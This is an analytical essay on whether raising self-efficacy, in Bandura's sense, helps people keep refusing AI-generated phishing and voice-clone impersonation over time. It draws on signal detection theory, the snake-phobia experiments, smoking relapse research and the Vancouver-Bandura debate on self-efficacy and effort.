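# Self-efficacy as a training target against AI-generated phishing and impersonation

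## Phishing, impersonation and the question of lasting refusal

Phishing is fraud by message, in which an attacker poses as a bank, an employer, a colleague or a relative to get a password, a payment or something else of value. Organisations have tried for years to teach people to resist it. Much of this training aims to raise self-efficacy, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for a person's belief that they can carry out a given action. The theory is that people who believe they can handle a phishing message will make the effort to examine it, will refuse, and will go on refusing. This theory took hold when a person had to write each message and a familiar voice on the phone was good evidence of who was calling. AI has weakened both conditions, and how much of the theory still holds is an open question.

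### The attacks and what AI changes

NIST, the US standards agency, collects several official definitions of phishing. Some cover only email and websites, while the broadest covers any use of computers to trick people into disclosing sensitive personal information. The broadest definition fits current phishing better, because the same fraud now reaches people by text message, phone call and video meeting.

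Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient using information about them, such as their manager's name or a conference they have just attended. Ordinary phishing sends one text to thousands of addresses and relies on the few who respond. Tailoring works better, but it used to take an attacker time on every message, so it stayed rare. In voice and video impersonation, the attacker might phone as a grandchild in trouble or join a video call as the finance director. Voice cloning software imitates a particular person's voice from recordings of it, and a deepfake is an image, video or recording that AI has made or altered to show someone doing or saying what they never did.

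AI mostly lowers the attacker's costs. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes fluent prose, so the spelling mistakes and odd phrasing that older training taught people to look for are much less useful as warning signs. It can also tailor messages to each recipient. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a field experiment on some 7,700 people at a university, in which software searched the web for each email address and a model wrote a personal message from the results. Tailoring cost about three US cents an email, and 10.0% of recipients clicked, compared with 3.9% for generic phishing. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes attacks built in a similar way from public social media data. With cloned voices, people can no longer rely on recognising who is speaking, which most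 never thought of as a check.

The financial losses are hard to measure. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, received reports of $3.5 billion in losses to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 level, but that total includes scams that didn't use AI. Bacon (2026), in *AI is giving hackers an edge*, reports FBI figures of more than $893 million in losses from AI-related crime in the same year, and Huffman (2026), in *AI is making financial scams harder to spot*, reports more than 22,000 complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI. Both FBI numbers depend on victims knowing or guessing that AI was involved, which they have little reason to suspect when a fake is well made.

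### Self-efficacy, confidence and accuracy

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a specific action under specific conditions. This belief can be stronger or weaker than their actual ability warrants.

"Self-efficacy" (Bandura, 1977), the paper that introduced the theory, distinguishes the belief that one can perform an action from an outcome expectancy, the estimate that the action will lead to a given result. Suppose an accounts clerk gets an urgent call from someone who sounds like her director and wants a transfer made within the hour. She may be quite sure that hanging up and ringing the director's usual number would settle the matter, which is an outcome expectancy. Her self-efficacy is her belief that she could bring herself to hang up on a voice that sounds like her boss. If she believes she couldn't, knowing the right procedure will not help her much. Bandura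 argued more generally that people who seriously doubt they can perform an action do not act on information about its benefits.

Self-efficacy is specific to an action, and phishing involves two different ones. Detection self-efficacy is the belief that one can tell a deceptive message, voice or face from a real one. Verification self-efficacy is the belief that one can hold off and check a request through a second, independent channel, even under pressure. The clerk needs only verification self-efficacy, because her call to the director's usual number works equally well against a poor imitation and a perfect one. This is why Huffman's advice to consumers comes down to placing the call yourself. Detection gets harder as the fakes get better. A reported rise in "self-efficacy" after training may be a rise in either belief, and the two may have very different consequences when AI writes the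 message.

Confidence is often confused with self-efficacy. Bandura, quoted in *Self Efficacy* (2022), was wary of the everyday word because it names a strength of belief without specifying "what the certainty is about". In studies of phishing detection, participants judge an email and then report how sure they are, so confidence refers to that one judgement. Someone can have high self-efficacy for spotting phishing in general and low confidence about a particular email.

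Accuracy is the share of judgements that turn out correct, and it may not change when either belief does. Bandura himself wrote that expectation alone will not produce the desired performance where people lack the underlying skills or have no incentive to use them.

### Sensitivity, criterion and calibration

Plain accuracy is a flawed measure. Someone who calls every email phishing will catch every phishing email but be useless at telling phishing from ordinary mail. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, addresses this by splitting performance into two parts. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account. In this account, each email gives the reader an impression of how suspicious it is. Phishing emails produce stronger impressions on average, but their range overlaps with that of ordinary mail. The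 reader sets a threshold and calls anything above it phishing.

Two observable rates follow. The hit rate is the share of phishing emails that the reader calls phishing. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine emails that the reader wrongly calls phishing. The function z converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then:

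d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", measures how well a reader can tell phishing emails from legitimate ones. A d′ of 0 means the reader cannot tell them apart at all. The response criterion, c, is the reader's threshold for calling an email phishing. When the task is to answer "phishing" or "not phishing", a negative c means the reader leans toward "phishing" and a positive c means the reader leans toward "not phishing".

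Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, works through an example of two people taking a memory test, and his figures apply directly to email. The table recasts the two as email readers, adds a third who mirrors the second, and assumes that half the emails are phishing.

| Reader | Phishing caught | Genuine mail wrongly flagged | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 84% | about 2 | 0 |
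| Suspicious | 98% | 50% | 74% | about 2 | about −1 |
| Trusting | 50% | 2% | 74% | about 2 | about +1 |

All three readers are equally good at telling phishing from genuine mail, and differ only in how suspicious an email must seem before they distrust it. Suppose a training course turns the balanced reader into the suspicious one. She now misses 2% of phishing emails instead of 16%, but she also distrusts half of her real mail, because she has become warier without getting better at telling the two apart. Wixted complains that researchers still commonly test people on only one kind of item, which makes it impossible to separate greater wariness from better discrimination. Simulated phishing tests, in which an organisation sends harmless imitations to its own staff and records what they do, have this problem because they count clicks on fakes but not the genuine messages that staff ignored.

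The formulas assume that both sets of impressions follow a normal curve with the same spread, but Stanislaw and Todorov warn that the equal spread in particular is often doubtful. Perfect scores are also a problem because z(100%) is infinite, so a hit rate of ten phishing emails out of ten is usually treated as 95%. On short tests, a few lucky answers can change d′ considerably.

Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches their accuracy. When well-calibrated people are 70% sure of their judgements, they are right about 70% of the time. The simplest measure is average confidence minus the share of correct judgements, so someone who is 85% sure on average and right 65% of the time is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Good calibration does not require skill. A reader who is right 55% of the time and knows it is a poor detector but well calibrated, and she has good reason to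 check by phone.

### Judging a message and acting on it

Judgement and action need to be measured separately, because people may ring the sender before paying even when they think a message is genuine, or click on one they find suspicious because their boss seems to be waiting. Canfield et al. (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, ran two online experiments in which one task asked participants whether an email was phishing and the other asked what they would do with it. Performance differed between the tasks. Participants behaved cautiously, but their limited ability to detect phishing still left them vulnerable.

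Later studies gave participants more actions to choose from. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, showed people 40 emails, some phishing and some genuine, and asked how malicious each seemed and whether they would keep it, bin it or look for more information. Participants in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) could open the link, investigate, delete or report. Reporting a fake may protect the whole office, whereas deleting it protects only one person. Someone looking for more information could verify the message by phoning the supposed sender on a known number, but they could also reply to the message, which would put them in contact with the attacker if it were fake. Participants in these studies also gave their answers on a screen, with no money at risk and no director pressing them by phone.

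Because of the gap between judging and acting, training can also target how people act. Canfield and Fischhoff (2018), in *Setting Priorities in Behavioral Interventions*, concluded from a cost-benefit analysis that reducing people's response bias brings greater net benefit than raising their sensitivity. If that is right, teaching people to act more carefully may be worth more than teaching them to detect phishing better. However, this depends heavily on the consequences of false alarms, which probably differ for a hospital, a bank and a pensioner at home.

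### Why refusing for months is harder than refusing once

Continued rejection means refusing deceptive requests repeatedly over the months after training ends. Small risks add up over that time. If a person has a probability p of falling for each attack, the chance that they fall for at least one of n attacks is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a p of 3%, the chance of at least one failure over 50 attacks is about 78%. If excellent training halved p to 1.5%, the chance would still be about 53%.

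At a failure rate of 3% per attack, a person is more likely than not to have failed at least once after 23 attacks. Halving the rate to 1.5% delays that point to 46 attacks. To bring the risk over 50 attacks down to 10%, the rate would have to fall to about 0.2%, roughly a fourteenth of its starting value. Attackers can also raise the rate. In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, switching from generic to machine-tailored email more than doubled the click rate, which would more than cancel the halving.

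The calculation assumes that attacks are independent and that every attack on every person carries the same risk, but neither is quite true. Canham, Dawkins and Jacobs, in *Not All Victims Are Created Equal*, studied "repeat clickers", people who repeatedly fall for phishing. In an extreme case, a tenth of the staff might fall for 30% of attacks and everyone else for none. The average rate would still be 3%, but after 50 attacks only about 10% of staff would ever have failed, instead of 78%. The expected number of failures per person is 1.5 in both cases, but different people need help, and an average click rate cannot show who they are. People may also be more careful for a while after falling for an attack, then become less careful after several quiet months.

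There is some reason to expect this wearing away. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their criterion drifts and not because they see less well. Email readers also have plenty of reason to relax their criterion. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 messages are phishing. The suspicious reader from the table would catch all or nearly all of them but would also flag 495 genuine messages, and nobody works like that for long. Even the balanced reader would flag about 158 genuine messages to catch 8 fakes. Real inboxes are easier in many ways, since most mail comes from known senders and raises no doubt, but readers are still under pressure to relax. A check that people apply only to requests for money, passwords or access, such as ringing back on a known number, affects far fewer genuine messages.

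### The question in testable form

Whether self-efficacy predicts later refusals and whether it causes them are separate questions that need different evidence. To test prediction, a study would record people's beliefs about their ability to perform a specific action, then track how they respond to deceptive requests over the following months. A questionnaire that asks about beliefs and behaviour on the same afternoon cannot test this. Even accurate prediction would leave the cause unclear. Skilled people have good reason to believe in themselves, so their skill may explain both the belief and the refusals. Refusing fakes may also raise self-efficacy, since Bandura considered success at a task one of its four sources, and someone who has refused many fakes will probably report more of it.

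The other question is whether raising self-efficacy causes more refusals. Testing this requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to training designed to strengthen self-efficacy, confirms that it rose, and tracks their behaviour for months afterwards. The most informative comparison group would learn the same skills without the boost to self-efficacy. The experiment would also have to include genuine messages, to distinguish a gain in sensitivity from a general rise in suspicion, and fakes of the quality that AI can now produce at low cost.

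## Bandura's theory of self-efficacy and what it predicts

Bandura developed his theory through work with people with severe phobias. By the mid-1970s, therapists could help such people handle the thing they feared, have them watch someone else handle it, or have them imagine it while deeply relaxed. Handling it worked best, which was puzzling because many psychologists had come to explain behaviour by what people think and expect. In *Self Efficacy*, Bandura argued that all these treatments work by changing patients' judgement of what they can do, and that successful action changes it most.

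According to Bandura, self-efficacy affects whether people start, how much effort they make and how long they keep going when things get difficult or unpleasant. People avoid situations they think they can't handle. Those who doubt themselves also stop early, so they never find out that they could have coped. Security training relies mostly on the claim about persistence.

People may give up on an action because they doubt they can do it or because they expect a bad result, which is a poor outcome expectation. The accounts clerk with the urgent call from her director may be sure that she could hang up but still expect a reprimand for it. Bandura thought that self-doubt calls for building skill and belief, while an expectation of punishment calls for a change in the person's surroundings. For example, the director could thank people for ringing back. If the clerk is right about the reprimand,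 a course that builds her self-belief will not help her much.

The two beliefs are harder to separate in practice. Schwarzer and Fuchs (1995), reviewing research on health habits, note that people who judge whether they can reach a goal usually already have in mind some means they expect to work. Schwarzer and Fuchs still think that expected outcomes count most while someone is deciding to change, and that self-efficacy continues to matter as the person makes the change and keeps it up.

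Self-efficacy varies in magnitude, generality and strength. Magnitude is how hard a task the person thinks they can manage. A clerk may feel able to query an unknown supplier's invoice but unable to hang up on her director. Generality is how far the belief extends, for instance from email, where she practised, to phone calls, where she didn't. Strength is how firmly she holds the belief, and so how well it survives a bad experience. Bandura therefore wanted researchers to ask about particular tasks, ordered by difficulty, rather than about confidence in general, and he later wrote a guide to building such scales.

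### Where the belief comes from

Bandura names four sources of self-efficacy. The strongest is mastery experience, a person's own success. Success raises self-efficacy and repeated failure lowers it, especially early on. After a run of successes, an occasional failure does little damage, and a failure later overcome through effort can make the person more persistent.

Succeeding at something easy does little to raise self-efficacy, because people learn nothing new about themselves. If they had a lot of help, they may credit the help, and if they succeeded with safeguards in place, they may still doubt themselves elsewhere. Bandura advises giving plenty of help at first, then withdrawing it, then having people practise alone in varied conditions. Bandura, Jeffery and Gajdos tested the last step in *Generalizing change through participant modeling with self-directed mastery*. People with phobias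 who practised alone after treatment changed in more areas of their lives than those who had only the treatment. A security course that ends with a quiz on ten crude fakes gives people an easy success and no practice on their own.

Watching others succeed is a weaker source of self-efficacy than succeeding oneself, because observers must infer their own ability from someone else's. It works better when the person they watch resembles them, struggles before succeeding and gets a clear result. For verification training, this favours a film of a nervous employee hanging up on a pushy caller over one of a security expert doing it smoothly.

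Telling people that they can cope is the easiest way to try to raise their self-efficacy, but Bandura thought it a poor method on its own. Persuasion gives people no experience of their own to fall back on, so the first failure can undo it. If the persuader also does nothing to help them succeed, they are likely to fail, which discredits the persuader and makes them doubt themselves more than before. The evidence he cites doesn't fully support this conclusion. In most of the experiments, therapists told people with phobias that a treatment would or wouldn't work, and this made little difference to the results. But as Bandura points out, this tells people what outcome to expect, not that they can cope, and the experimenters mostly didn't check whether anyone believed it. He allows that persuasion helps when it comes with practical aids, which a poster telling staff that they are the company's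 best defence doesn't provide.

People also judge their ability by how they feel, and take a pounding heart as a sign that they can't manage. Experimenters gave people with phobias false readings suggesting that they were calm, but this had little or no effect on how they behaved. An impersonator who invents an emergency produces this kind of arousal, which may weaken the target's belief that they can resist just when they need it.

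Bandura (1989), in *Perceived Self-Efficacy in the Exercise of Control Over AIDS Infection*, later turned these ideas into a programme for self-protection that combines information, social and self-regulatory skills, guided practice with corrective feedback, and social support. He thought the best ways to raise self-efficacy were practice in simulated situations and community involvement.

### The snake experiment

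Bandura, Adams and Beyer ran the main experiment behind the theory, on adults whose fear of snakes interfered with their lives. In the participant modelling group, a therapist helped each person through increasingly frightening contact with a boa constrictor, ending with the snake crawling freely in their lap. Each person then had a short time to practise alone. A modelling group only watched the therapist do the same things, for the same length of time. A control group had no treatment.

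Before and after treatment, each participant went through a list of 18 tasks in order of increasing threat. They privately marked the tasks they thought they could do and rated their certainty about each on a 100-point scale, in steps of ten. The experimenters then tested them with another kind of boa and a corn snake, neither of which had been used in treatment. The corn snake looks very different from a boa but is about as frightening.

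Participant modelling improved self-efficacy and behaviour towards snakes most, followed by modelling alone, and the control group changed least. People with higher self-efficacy at the end of treatment then did more with the snakes. The correlation was .83 after participant modelling and .84 after modelling alone, so the self-efficacy ratings account for about 70% of the variation in behaviour. Task by task, people's expectations matched what they did in 89% of cases after participant modelling and 86% after modelling alone. For tasks they had never managed before treatment, the figures were 82% and 79%.

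People who watched for longer also gained more. Each person in the modelling group watched for as long as a partner in the other group took to finish treatment, so viewing times varied widely. Brief watching raised the level of self-efficacy by 9% and behaviour by 10%, while repeated watching raised the level of self-efficacy by 44% and behaviour by 35%.

Self-efficacy was clearly better than past performance at predicting how people would do with an unfamiliar snake, and at most slightly better with a familiar one. Bandura compared the two predictors among people who had completed every task during treatment, to answer the objection that people were just reporting what they had already done. Predicting from past performance that they would all complete every task in the test was wrong for 28% of them with the similar, familiar snake and 52% with the unfamiliar corn snake. Predicting full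 success only for people with full self-efficacy gave errors of 21% and 24%.

Some agreement between what people expect to do and what they then do arises by chance, so agreement figures in the eighties are less impressive than they sound. Bandura and Adams (1977), in *Analysis of Self-Efficacy Theory of Behavioral Change*, found 84% agreement among ten people with phobias, whom they had treated by having them imagine frightening scenes while relaxed until the scenes no longer made them anxious. Bandura (1980), in *Gauging the Relationship Between Self-Efficacy Judgment and Action*, calculated the agreement expected by chance for one of the ten, who expected to do 24 of 36 tasks and did 21. Chance alone would produce a match on 24 × 21 / 36 = 14 tasks that the person did and 12 × 15 / 36 = 5 that they didn't, for a total of 19 of 36, or 53%. The person's expectations actually matched their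 performance on 33 of 36 tasks, or 92%.

Bandura estimated that, across all ten people, the ratings would be right 58% of the time by chance. The psychologist Irving Kirsch used a different method and estimated 72%. Bandura thought this absurdly high because Kirsch's method treats a weightlifter who can lift 100 pounds as equally likely to claim 30 or 300. The ratings closed about 62% of the gap between chance and perfect prediction by Bandura's estimate, and about 43% by Kirsch's. Both are respectable results from a very small sample.

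### Cause, and how long the effect lasts

Self-efficacy could predict what people do without causing it. *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency* (Bandura, 1982) describes experiments that test causation more directly. The experimenters treated people with phobias until their self-efficacy reached a preset level, then tested them. Those at higher levels did more, and the same people did more when the experimenters raised their level further. In one version, participants only watched someone else, so they had no successes of their own on which to base their self-efficacy.

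This is the best causal evidence in the early work, but the model also showed participants how snakes behave and how to handle them, so they gained knowledge and technique along with self-efficacy. Likewise, if a phishing course teaches a useful procedure and also raises people's belief that they can follow it, better behaviour afterwards could come from either.

The experiments also provide little evidence about behavior months later, because Bandura and Adams gave their final test within a week of treatment. Research on smoking is more relevant to repeatedly rejecting phishing and impersonation attempts, because a former smoker has to keep refusing after help has ended. Bandura describes a study in which people who had just quit rated their ability to resist smoking in various situations. Their ratings predicted who would relapse in the following months, how soon, and even where they would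 first slip. People with high self-efficacy regained control after a slip, while those with low self-efficacy tended to relapse completely.

Schwarzer and Fuchs report correlations from −.34 to −.69 between this kind of self-efficacy and relapse, which would account for between 12% and 48% of the variation. This is well below the snake results, as one would expect over a longer period. They also report that self-efficacy predicted relapse when measured after treatment but not before. Surveying untrained employees may therefore do little to predict who will resist attacks later.

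Smoking is still an imperfect comparison with phishing. People who find quitting easy may rate their self-efficacy highly for that reason, and a smoker who slips always knows it, whereas someone deceived by a phishing message may not.

### Where belief and performance come apart

On Bandura's account, belief is not enough without skills and incentive. The snake phobics already had both, since they were physically able to touch a snake and had come for help because they wanted to be able to do it. They differed in whether they could bring themselves to do it, and the self-efficacy ratings measured something very close to that. One could even read the ratings as statements of how far people were willing to go.

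Ringing a director back is similar to the task in the snake tests. The clerk knows how to use a phone, and the hard part is calling while the director insists there is no time. Judging whether an email is fake is different, because believing that one can spot a fake doesn't make the signs visible. The very high correlations from the snake tests are therefore a reasonable guide to verification self-efficacy but a poor guide to detection self-efficacy.

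Belief and performance also diverge when people misunderstand what a task demands. People who underestimate the demands overrate their ability, and vice versa. Bandura therefore insisted that participants know beforehand what they would have to do and in what circumstances, and his participants with phobias had a list of tasks. An employee who agrees that she can recognise phishing has no such list. She is probably thinking of the fakes she has noticed, which don't include any that were convincing enough to fool her.

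Bandura observes that people stop judging their ability at routine tasks and start again only when the task or circumstances change significantly. Reading email is very routine. AI has made phishing emails much more convincing, but a convincing fake looks like ordinary mail, so readers may not notice a change that would make them reassess their ability to spot one.

### The threat reversed

In the snake experiments, people feared something safe, and treatment worked by getting them to drop their defences. A phishing target, by contrast, faces something dangerous that seems safe and has to keep their defences up.

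In Bandura's explanation of lasting change, people who persist with a frightening but safe activity keep getting experience that corrects their fear. Someone with a snake phobia who holds a snake discovers within minutes that nothing terrible happens, and each further contact confirms it. An employee who keeps opening mail also finds that, nearly every time, nothing terrible happens, so the same process makes the employee less wary even though some messages are dangerous.

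Bandura's account of avoidance offers some hope here. He argues that self-protective behaviour is hard to get rid of once established, because people who always avoid a hazard never learn that it has gone, and credit their caution when no harm comes. An employee who deletes anything odd might likewise credit her caution for the lack of fraud. But hardly anyone can avoid email as completely as a phobic can avoid snakes. Most of the messages an employee hesitates over will turn out to be real, and each one is evidence that she needn't have hesitated.

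### The missing feedback

People handling requests get most of their feedback from the cases that matter least.

| The request is | The person | What they usually find out |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | Refuses | Nothing |
| Fake | Complies | A loss, perhaps weeks later, or nothing if the attacker only took a password |
| Genuine | Complies | Work carries on as normal, so trust seems justified |
| Genuine | Refuses | The sender often asks again, so caution seems a mistake |

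In this setting, the mastery experiences that Bandura's theory relies on are correct refusals, but someone who deletes a fake message seldom gets confirmation that she was right, even if she strongly suspects it. People can also mistake a successful fraud for a safe interaction. If a copied login page takes someone's password and then sends her to the real page, she has no reason to think that anything went wrong.

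If 10 of every 1,000 messages are phishing, a person who trusted every message would still handle 990 correctly. She might fairly conclude that she is good with email, but her success rate would not measure her ability to detect phishing. An employer can supply some of the missing feedback by telling staff which messages were fake, though learning that a crude imitation was fake would teach them little about detecting a good one.

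Checking by phone is unusual because the clerk who rings the director's usual number finds out at once whether he made the request. Even if the request is genuine, she has practised holding off and verifying, and she has a success to remember that can build her verification self-efficacy. But nearly all these calls will confirm the request, so over a year she may become surer that she can check and less sure that checking is worthwhile. Her self-efficacy would rise while her outcome expectation fell, and a questionnaire that measured only self-efficacy would not detect the fall.

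### Belief that survives failure

Bandura considers it a strength that firm self-efficacy survives disconfirming experience, and for verification it probably is. The clerk may ring back, only to find that the request is real and the director is annoyed. That one call may be enough to stop her from checking again if her self-efficacy is weak, but if it is strong she will probably ring back next time too, just as the former smokers with high self-efficacy recovered after a slip.

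The same firmness could do harm in detection. Someone confident in her ability to spot fakes can blame a busy day or an unusually clever attack when she falls for one, and keep judging messages by eye. Bandura notes that failures lower self-efficacy less when people blame unusual circumstances rather than their ability. Repeated failures should eventually lower her confidence, but only if she learns of them. Kirsch adds that experience at a task makes self-efficacy more stable and feedback less effective, and that self-efficacy is harder to change after unbroken reward than after occasional reward. Someone who has used email for ten years with no known failures has had nearly unbroken reward, so her self-efficacy may be hard to change.

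In Bandura's account, overestimating one's abilities also has drawbacks, because it leads people to take on things they can't do. He thought some self-doubt helps people prepare, since those who feel supremely capable see little need to study. Psychologists have long disputed whether strong self-belief makes people slacken more generally.

### Predictions for phishing and impersonation

Bandura developed the theory for a different problem, so applying it to phishing requires some assumptions. The main ones are that good AI-made fakes leave readers few usable cues, that people rarely learn whether their judgements were right, and that calling a known number works however good the fake is. These assumptions lead to three predictions about detection self-efficacy.

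1. Detection self-efficacy goes with higher sensitivity (d′) only where fakes still contain cues that people can use. With fluent AI-written messages and good voice clones, the relationship should be weak or absent. Finding that people who rate themselves highly really are better at picking out such fakes would count against this.

2. Training that raises detection self-efficacy without raising sensitivity does not produce more refusals of good fakes. It may produce fewer, because people who trust their own judgement have less reason to check.

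3. Without feedback, detection self-efficacy stays steady or rises over the months while accuracy stays the same or falls. Prompt feedback on both fake and genuine messages should bring the belief closer to actual skill.

Verification is more like the situations where Bandura's theory did well. Schwarzer and Fuchs describe a similar case in sexual health, where insisting on a condom takes some technical skill and the nerve to persuade a reluctant partner. In its summary of *Self Efficacy*, the Stanford Center on Longevity cites studies showing that people can recognise a scam call and know they should hang up, but can't get themselves to do it. More knowledge would not help these people, but practice might.

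4. Verification self-efficacy predicts whether people check a risky request, and does so about equally well for crude and excellent fakes. This holds only if the kind of request, such as a change of bank details, prompts the check. If people check only when something seems suspicious, an excellent fake will get past those with the strongest belief in their ability to check.

5. Rehearsing the check against an insistent caller, with help at first and then alone, raises verification self-efficacy more and for longer than encouragement or a demonstration.

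6. Verification self-efficacy at the end of training predicts who is still checking months later and who starts again after a lapse. Ratings from before training should predict much less. The smoking research supports this one most directly, though a correlation would not show that the belief was the cause.

7. Raising verification self-efficacy changes little where checking brings a reprimand, where nobody can find the right number, or where years of confirmed requests have convinced people that checks are pointless. In such places a change in the rules, or in how managers react, should do more than training. Part of the remedy may lie beyond the individual, in what Bandura calls collective efficacy, a group's shared belief in what it can do together.

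## Experiments on whether strong self-efficacy reduces effort

Bandura expected people with stronger self-efficacy to try harder, but some psychologists argued that a rise in a person's self-efficacy may make her try less hard and do worse on her next attempt at the same task. If that holds for phishing, a course that convinces staff they can handle it could make them read their email less carefully. Nearly all the experiments in this dispute use games, exams and puzzles, so they are only indirect evidence about phishing.

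### Effort as a response to a gap

The argument that strong self-efficacy reduces effort comes from control theory, which W. T. Powers applied to human behaviour in the 1970s. A thermostat compares a room's temperature with its setting and runs the heating until the two match. Powers thought people similarly compare how things are with how they want them to be, and work harder when the gap is larger. According to Cinks and Austers (2021), Bandura expected people to improve after both success and failure, while control theory predicts improvement after failure and decline after success.

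Self-efficacy matters here because people often can't see how far they are from their goal and have to estimate it. Suppose a reader wants to be 95% sure that an email is genuine before she acts on it, and a quick look justifies being 80% sure. If she thinks she is a good judge of email, she may already feel 95% sure and stop checking. A less confident colleague with the same evidence feels 80% sure and goes on to check the sender's address. The first reader needn't be aware of any of this, since control theorists hold that people do much of the comparing between their goal and their current state subconsciously.

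### Mastermind games and exam grades

Jeffrey Vancouver, a psychologist at Ohio University, tested the idea with Mastermind, a game in which the player works out a hidden pattern of colours from feedback on each guess. *The changing signs in the relationships among self-efficacy, personal goals, and performance* (Vancouver, Thompson and Williams, 2001) reports on 56 undergraduates who played repeatedly. According to LearnLab's *Overconfidence in Self-Efficacy*, players rated their self-efficacy by how many tries they expected to need. Good games raised a player's self-efficacy, but higher self-efficacy was associated with a worse next game.

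Players who reported higher goals also did worse, although both sides expect higher goals to help. Vancouver suspected that players were adjusting their stated goals to match the scores they expected. In a second study in the same paper, with 185 undergraduates, the experimenters therefore set the goals themselves. Harder goals then led to better play, and among players given a difficult goal, those with higher self-efficacy also performed better.

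In *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*, Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002) tried to show that high self-efficacy causes worse performance. They manipulated the self-efficacy of 43 of 87 undergraduates, and those whose self-efficacy they raised did worse in the next game. In the second study, 104 undergraduates also reported how sure they were that they had used earlier feedback well. Those with higher self-efficacy were overconfident about this and made more logical errors, guesses that contradicted what the game had already shown them. This is the most useful result in the series for phishing, because the players had the information they needed but didn't think it through.

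Vancouver and Kendall (2006), in *When self-efficacy negatively relates to motivation and performance in a learning context*, studied students in a real course with repeated exams. About two days before each exam, students estimated the grade they would get if they sat it immediately, and said how long they planned to study. When a student's estimate was higher than usual for her, she planned to study less, and her grade tended to be slightly lower. The result for study time is fairly solid, but the one for grades is fragile. Its p-value was .046, and it rose to .051 when Vancouver reran the analysis with newer software in *Response to Bandura*, though the estimated effect was the same. He had expected little effect on grades, because they would suffer only if students badly misjudged their preparation and relied on that misjudgement when deciding how long to study.

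### Bandura and Locke's reply

In *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited*, Bandura and Locke (2003) answered the Mastermind papers with nine meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. These showed that self-efficacy is generally associated with stronger motivation and better performance. Bandura and Locke thought it implausible that belief in one's abilities should be "self-debilitating" given so much evidence to the contrary.

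Bandura and Locke's best theoretical point is that people, unlike thermostats, raise their own targets as well as trying to meet them. A runner who meets her target time, for example, usually picks a faster one. They call this discrepancy production and argue that self-efficacy encourages it, because people who believe they can do more set themselves harder goals. Vancouver accepts that self-efficacy leads people to take on harder goals and stay committed to them, but disagrees with Bandura and Locke about what happens once the goal is fixed. In ordinary email use the goal usually is fixed, since few people respond to a good week by resolving to examine their messages more strictly.

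Bandura also objected that Mastermind was close to a guessing game, because each game had a new random pattern and players couldn't build on earlier ones. Vancouver replied that players' average self-efficacy correlated .54 with their average performance, which would be very unlikely if the game were pure luck. The correlation shows that skill matters in Mastermind but not that persistence helps, and Vancouver grants that players would learn little in such short sessions. Bandura's theory gives self-efficacy its largest role where people keep going long enough to improve, so the game doesn't test much of what he claimed.

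The nine meta-analyses also have a weakness. Most research on self-efficacy compares different people, and able people both perform well and know that they do. Vancouver notes that the link between self-efficacy and later performance usually becomes negligible when researchers control for past performance. Bandura replies that past performance already reflects past self-efficacy, so controlling for it removes part of the effect under study. Vancouver concedes that this could be right. To avoid this problem, he followed the same people over time and tested whether a person does better when she is more confident than usual.

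### How the two correlations can point in opposite directions

In this invented example, three office workers each sort three batches of test emails, rating their self-efficacy out of 100 before each batch. Each cell gives the rating, then the share of emails sorted correctly.

| Worker | Least sure | In between | Most sure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30, 52% | 40, 50% | 50, 48% | 40, 50% |
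| Ben | 50, 64% | 60, 62% | 70, 60% | 60, 62% |
| Cara | 70, 76% | 80, 74% | 90, 72% | 80, 74% |

In the last column, people with more self-efficacy do better, by 6 percentage points for every 10 points of self-efficacy, but within any row, the same person does worse when her self-efficacy is higher, by 2 percentage points for every 10. Pooling all nine batches without regard to who did which would give a correlation of about +.81 and hide the declines within each row.

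Cara is more accurate than Ana and knows it, so people with higher self-efficacy are more accurate on average. Within each person, accuracy falls as self-efficacy rises, which could be because they put in less effort. A manager who saw only the averages might try to raise Ana's self-efficacy rating from 30 to 50, expecting her accuracy to rise by about 12 points. If the pattern within her is causal, her accuracy would fall by 4 points.

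Real data can show the same split in a weaker form. *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive* (Beck and Schmidt, 2015) reports a maths test taken by 70 students, in which self-efficacy correlated .50 with scores between people and −.07 within them. Within-person correlations this close to zero are typical.

### What the pooled results show

Sitzmann and Yeo (2013), in *A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain*, pooled studies that followed the same people over time to test whether self-efficacy improves later performance or mostly reflects earlier performance. The correlation between a person's self-efficacy and their next performance was .23. But people who practise a task get better at it and more confident over time, so the two rise together even if neither affects the other. When Sitzmann and Yeo controlled for this trend,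 the correlation fell to .06 and was no longer statistically significant. The correlation between past performance and later self-efficacy was about .4.

Richard, Diefendorff and Martin (2006) found in *Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation* that performance raised later self-efficacy, but self-efficacy did not raise later performance. This held for both classroom exams and a computerised learning task.

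The average effect is roughly nil, although Bandura's theory predicts a clear positive effect and Vancouver's Mastermind results suggest a negative one. For training, the more troubling finding is that self-efficacy strongly follows performance, since a rise in self-efficacy after a course may only reflect that the course went well. Exaly's *Jeffrey B Vancouver publications by year* lists a 2018 paper on this question in the journal *Human Performance*. According to its title, self-efficacy does not appear to mediate training's effect on performance, meaning that training helped people, but apparently not through their belief in themselves.

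An average near zero can also result from positive effects in some conditions and negative effects in others. Vancouver and Purl (2017), in *Computational Model of Self-Efficacy's Various Effects on Performance*, built a computer model of self-regulation to account for both. Most of the other evidence is about which conditions produce which effect.

### Time, doubt and preparation

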